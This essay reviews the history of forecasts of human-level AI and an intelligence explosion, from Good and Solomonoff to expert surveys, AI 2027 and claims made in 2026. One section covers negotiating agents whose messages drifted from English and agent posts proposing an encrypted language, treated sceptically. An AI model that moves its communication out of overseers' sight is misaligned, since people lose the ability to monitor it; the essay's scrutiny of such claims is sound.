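In a 1962 article, I. J. Good imagined machines with the intelligence of lizards and babies, and guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion, as quoted by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016). By 1965 he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. A reliable forecaster could be wrong almost half the time about events like that, so this miss counts less against him than the one for 1978.

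Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, offered a model as well as dates:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and it starts at 1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give:

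dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth depends on c², and c reaches infinity in a finite time. This is the φ = 2 case of the growth equation. Solomonoff calculated that it takes 4.6 years if R = 1, 11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.5 years if R = 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, so the explosion looks very hard to avoid.

Solomonoff estimated that computers equal to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 2036. He knew that a real community can't become infinite, but he thought it could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

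Solomonoff's second equation, which assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, has not matched the evidence well. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to the equation, 18 times as many researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed roughly the same. The real feedback therefore seems weaker than the equation assumes, though it could still be strong enough for an explosion.

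In an afterthought, he also argued that a large machine whose parts can share everything they know would be much more productive than separate scientists who can only talk to each other. Agents that exchange posts or files are more like the scientists, because they pass each other text rather than the contents of their networks.

### Computers that arrived on time

The roboticist Hans Moravec several times changed his predicted date for a computer as powerful as the brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that in the 1970s he put the brain's power at about a trillion operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that powerful in about ten years. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, so he predicted instead that a supercomputer could reach that power in about 20 years, if people put in as much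 effort as the weapons laboratories did. Neither forecast really failed, since nobody made the effort it depended on.

Moravec (1998) says in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that his book *Mind Children* (1988) "rescheduled" humanlike performance to 2028, on $10,000 personal computers. By 1988, he had raised his estimate of the brain's power to 10 trillion operations per second.

The hardware arrived earlier than predicted. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second. Sony's PlayStation 5, which cost $500 when it came out in 2020, has about the same speed. Neither machine was anywhere near as intelligent as a person. Moravec had meanwhile raised his estimate again, to 100 trillion, but his method still predicts only when computing will be cheap. People also have to work out what software to run.

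Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, relied on the same hardware trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he also gave a range of calendar years to keep his predicted date from moving later as time passed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, used an argument much like Solomonoff's in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. The blogger Papworth quotes a version that gives 2021 as the date. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel lists two other early dates, one for nanotechnology that could destroy humanity and one for an AI that Yudkowsky's own team would build. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked unfavourable examples and that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the first of them.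 Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2002.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he chose that date because he expected the computing capacity produced each year by the mid-2040s to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He rejected the early 2030s because he thought machines would not yet have expanded our intelligence enough. NZ Herald reports that he repeated the 2045 date at 76, when he published a sequel.

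| Prediction | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century" | 2000 | No such machine, but he gave only a probability |
| Solomonoff, 1985, on a general theory of AI | "anything between 1 and 50 years is possible" | 2035 | Open, but his likelier range of 2 to 25 years has passed |
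| Moravec, 1988 | humanlike performance for $10,000 in forty years | 2028 | Hardware early, performance open |
| Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means" | 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999, on nanotechnology | "no later than 2010" | 2010 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010" | 2020 | Failed |
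| Kurzweil, 2005 | "I set the date for the Singularity" as 2045 | 2045 | Open |

Vinge's first prediction is too vague because "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" could refer to the chips alone. If researchers build a superhuman AI in 2029 on the sort of chips that existed in 2023, the prediction could still be counted as correct. Solomonoff's fifty-year range is too wide to exclude much. Every clear failure in the table gave a date that was too early, which is expected because no date can yet be shown to be too late.

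Kurzweil has also made many smaller predictions that people can already check. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* reports that he claims 86% accuracy for 147 of them. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied AI predictions closely, recruited volunteers to score 105 statements Kurzweil had made about 2019. According to Slashdot, the 34 volunteers judged 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false.

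Kurzweil's own score isn't directly comparable, because he marked himself on a different set of predictions. But someone other than the forecaster should do the scoring, especially when the wording is open to interpretation. Some readers have suggested that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, he may be good at predicting what will happen but bad at predicting when, and the 2019 predictions that the volunteers scored should do much better if they are scored again in 2029.

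### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a much larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if it was a range. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or for AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

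The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made. That distance is convenient for forecasters, because the subject seems urgent but they may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the idea.

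Their most widely quoted result was that experts did no better than anyone else. Of the expert predictions, 21 of 62 (34%) fell in the range of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 (39%) by non-experts, and the two sets were distributed similarly overall.

But *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this comparison rests on a spreadsheet error. The published data had a column for "expert authority", which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert opinion rather than, say, a model, but no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. The "expert authority" column contained 62 predictions based on expert opinion, exactly the number of supposed experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others, depending on whether they had given reasons. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a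 non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's actual field:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although the samples are small. Researchers trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, and their predictions were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. This could be because they knew more about the problem, or because people who expect quick success are more likely to work on it.

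The predictions still cluster, but less strongly among ordinary AI researchers than among those working on general AI. If ordinary AI researchers' predictions for the next 75 years were evenly spread, about 15% would fall in any 15-year period, but 27% fall in the cluster. For researchers working on general AI, the cluster contains 54% of predictions, compared with the 18% expected from an even spread.

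Armstrong and Sotala also compared recent predictions with 15 that had already failed and found the same pattern. They inferred that the recent ones probably suffered from the same biases. This inference is weaker than it looks, because only predictions with deadlines up to 2012 could have failed by then, so the failed group favours short timelines regardless of any errors in the forecasters' reasoning. A forecast from 1980 of AI in 2060 may be just as bad, but it could not yet be counted as a failure.

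Their sample also overrepresents people who wanted to publish a date. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed dozens of computer scientists. Most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right, but the whole survey seems to count as a single prediction in the data. Remembering only the famous failures makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

Armstrong and Sotala's stronger argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to be good at tasks that they repeat often and that give them quick feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI does it rarely and may wait thirty years to learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that mainly takes effort, which managers can schedule fairly well, from insights, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody can schedule.

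AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* also reports that older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions, apart from the very oldest. This is weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events. If people say "in 20 years" in both 1990 and 2010, for example, they have moved the expected date from 2010 to 2030 without becoming less confident about it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

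Sceptics and cautious forecasters have also made mistakes, and in the last decade their mistakes have often been worse. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs for the board game Go, told Wired that a program might need ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of writing a good high school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them for students in 2022. The forecast date for AI outperforming humans at every task was about 2061. A similar survey in 2022 gave 2060, and one in 2023 gave 2047. The date had moved 13 years earlier in a single year and was now 24 years away, just inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala had warned about.

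About half the researchers in the 2016 survey also thought a weakened version of the argument for an intelligence explosion had at least a 40% chance of being right. So the idea was respectable among researchers, even though most of them thought the necessary AI was decades away.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave this an average chance of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on political and economic questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems did it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, but both groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks. Despite their general forecasting skill, the superforecasters apparently assumed that the future would look too much like the past.

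In early 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI around the middle of the century, but by the following year they expected it in the early 2030s. Their unusually specific definition requires the AI to pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, write code and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. These criteria make it possible to score the forecast, but they would exclude an AI that was brilliant at research but had no suitable robot to control.

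*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is much closer to a forecast of an intelligence explosion. In its month-by-month scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers by March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. It also included numbers that people could check sooner. For example, it predicted that agents would solve 85% of the problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models at that time solved about 75%.

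When Kokotajlo's group graded its own predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer would become about 35, putting it in March 2028. This error is far smaller than those in the mathematics tournament or Good's guess of 1978. The grading is also more useful than a single date because readers can see early whether events are falling behind. It provides little evidence about the later part of the scenario, where AI speeds up its own development and small errors in the estimated strength of the feedback would matter most.

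These results make it hard to dismiss a new forecast just because its author is an enthusiast. Over the past decade, optimists often predicted benchmark scores better than others did. But doing well at benchmarks is different from starting an intelligence explosion, and no predicted date for an explosion has yet proved correct.

### Earlier reports of a machine language

In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented a language that humans could not understand. The experiment, which Mike Lewis and colleagues described in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), was meant to teach agents to negotiate. The agents had to divide books, hats and balls, which each agent valued differently. They first learned to imitate human negotiations and then practised against another agent to get better deals.

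When both agents kept learning from each other, their messages drifted away from English. One wrote, "balls have zero to me to me to me to me." The scoring didn't reward grammar, and repeating a phrase may have helped to express a quantity. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they stopped updating one agent, which kept the conversation closer to English. They had not panicked or lost control, and one of them, Dhruv Batra, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

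The drift was real, and it passes the interaction test more convincingly than most of Moltbook does, because training against another agent changed how each agent wrote. But a code that two programs use to divide up balls is a very small convention. The agents didn't build on it, and there was no sign that it made them better at anything outside the game.

Act I, a chat server that started in 2024, is closer to Moltbook. People and several language models talked in the same channels, and the organisers wanted to see what behaviour would emerge. Participants shared striking exchanges in which the models joked, argued and responded to each other's moods. They picked these exchanges from much longer logs, and people in the channels could influence the conversations. The models also read each other's messages as part of their prompts, so you would expect them to briefly pick up each other's style.

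In both cases, something did happen between the programs, but people exaggerated it. The Facebook agents had a code, which the press reported as a secret language and an emergency. The Moltbook posts proposing an encrypted language were weaker evidence than the Facebook code, since proposing a language is much easier than having one. Checking the claims in each case meant finding out what the programs' designers had asked for, what the programs did without each other, and who had chosen the examples.

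A sceptic who had learned from the Facebook story to expect a dull explanation would have been wrong about much of what happened on the July message board at OpenAI. Investigators there had most of the logs and confirmed that the agents had coordinators, vetoes and mailboxes.

### Whether the claims made in 2026 could fail

The statement that "we are in the singularity" is harder to test than a prediction that the singularity will come by 2045, because it has no deadline and neither Altman nor Musk tied it to a measurement that could show it to be wrong. Kurzweil's definition is easier to test, since economists could estimate how much computing capacity the world produces. Even then, Moravec's experience suggests that the predicted computers might arrive on time without the predicted transformation.

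Musk predicted at Davos that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest. He didn't say how to measure this, so he and his critics could look at the same model in 2028 and disagree about whether he was right. To settle the question, they would have to agree on a set of tasks and on which humans to compare the model with, as Metaculus users did.

Claims about AI research are much easier to test. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 could turn out to be too high when more models come out. The same goes for the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated for a self-sustaining loop. Someone who believes that an explosion has begun could predict how much faster the index will rise in each of the next two years. If it kept rising by 14 or 15 points a year, that prediction would be wrong.

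The meaning of the claim has also changed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few new insights and little computing power building an AI that rewrote itself. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky thought world output could then plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated content, and Garfinkel thinks progress since then has fitted Hanson's side better, though neither foresaw today's methods. The kind of explosion Yudkowsky imagined would be obvious once it began. A gradual version is more plausible but much easier to announce too soon.

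### How much the old misses should count

A long history of premature announcements is a reason to think that people make them easily, so each new one is weaker evidence. In an invented example, someone starts with a 2% chance that an intelligence explosion is under way, and then several heads of AI companies announce that it is. They would announce this 90% of the time if it were true. If they would announce it only 10% of the time when nothing unusual was happening, the estimate should rise to about 16%, but if they would announce it 60% of the time anyway, the estimate should rise only to about 3%.

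The history has no such effect on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the moment. Good's mistake about 1978 is not evidence about whether the time it takes Anthropic to improve a model has halved. It is only a reason to be more careful about inferring an explosion from that measurement, since Good and Solomonoff inferred one too quickly.

Earlier failures also don't show that an explosion will never happen. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were wrong, and so was anyone who repeated the forecast in 1978. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the record of failed chess predictions was at its longest just a year before a computer won. Any deadline that passes before an event first happens is a miss, whether the event is a year away or impossible.
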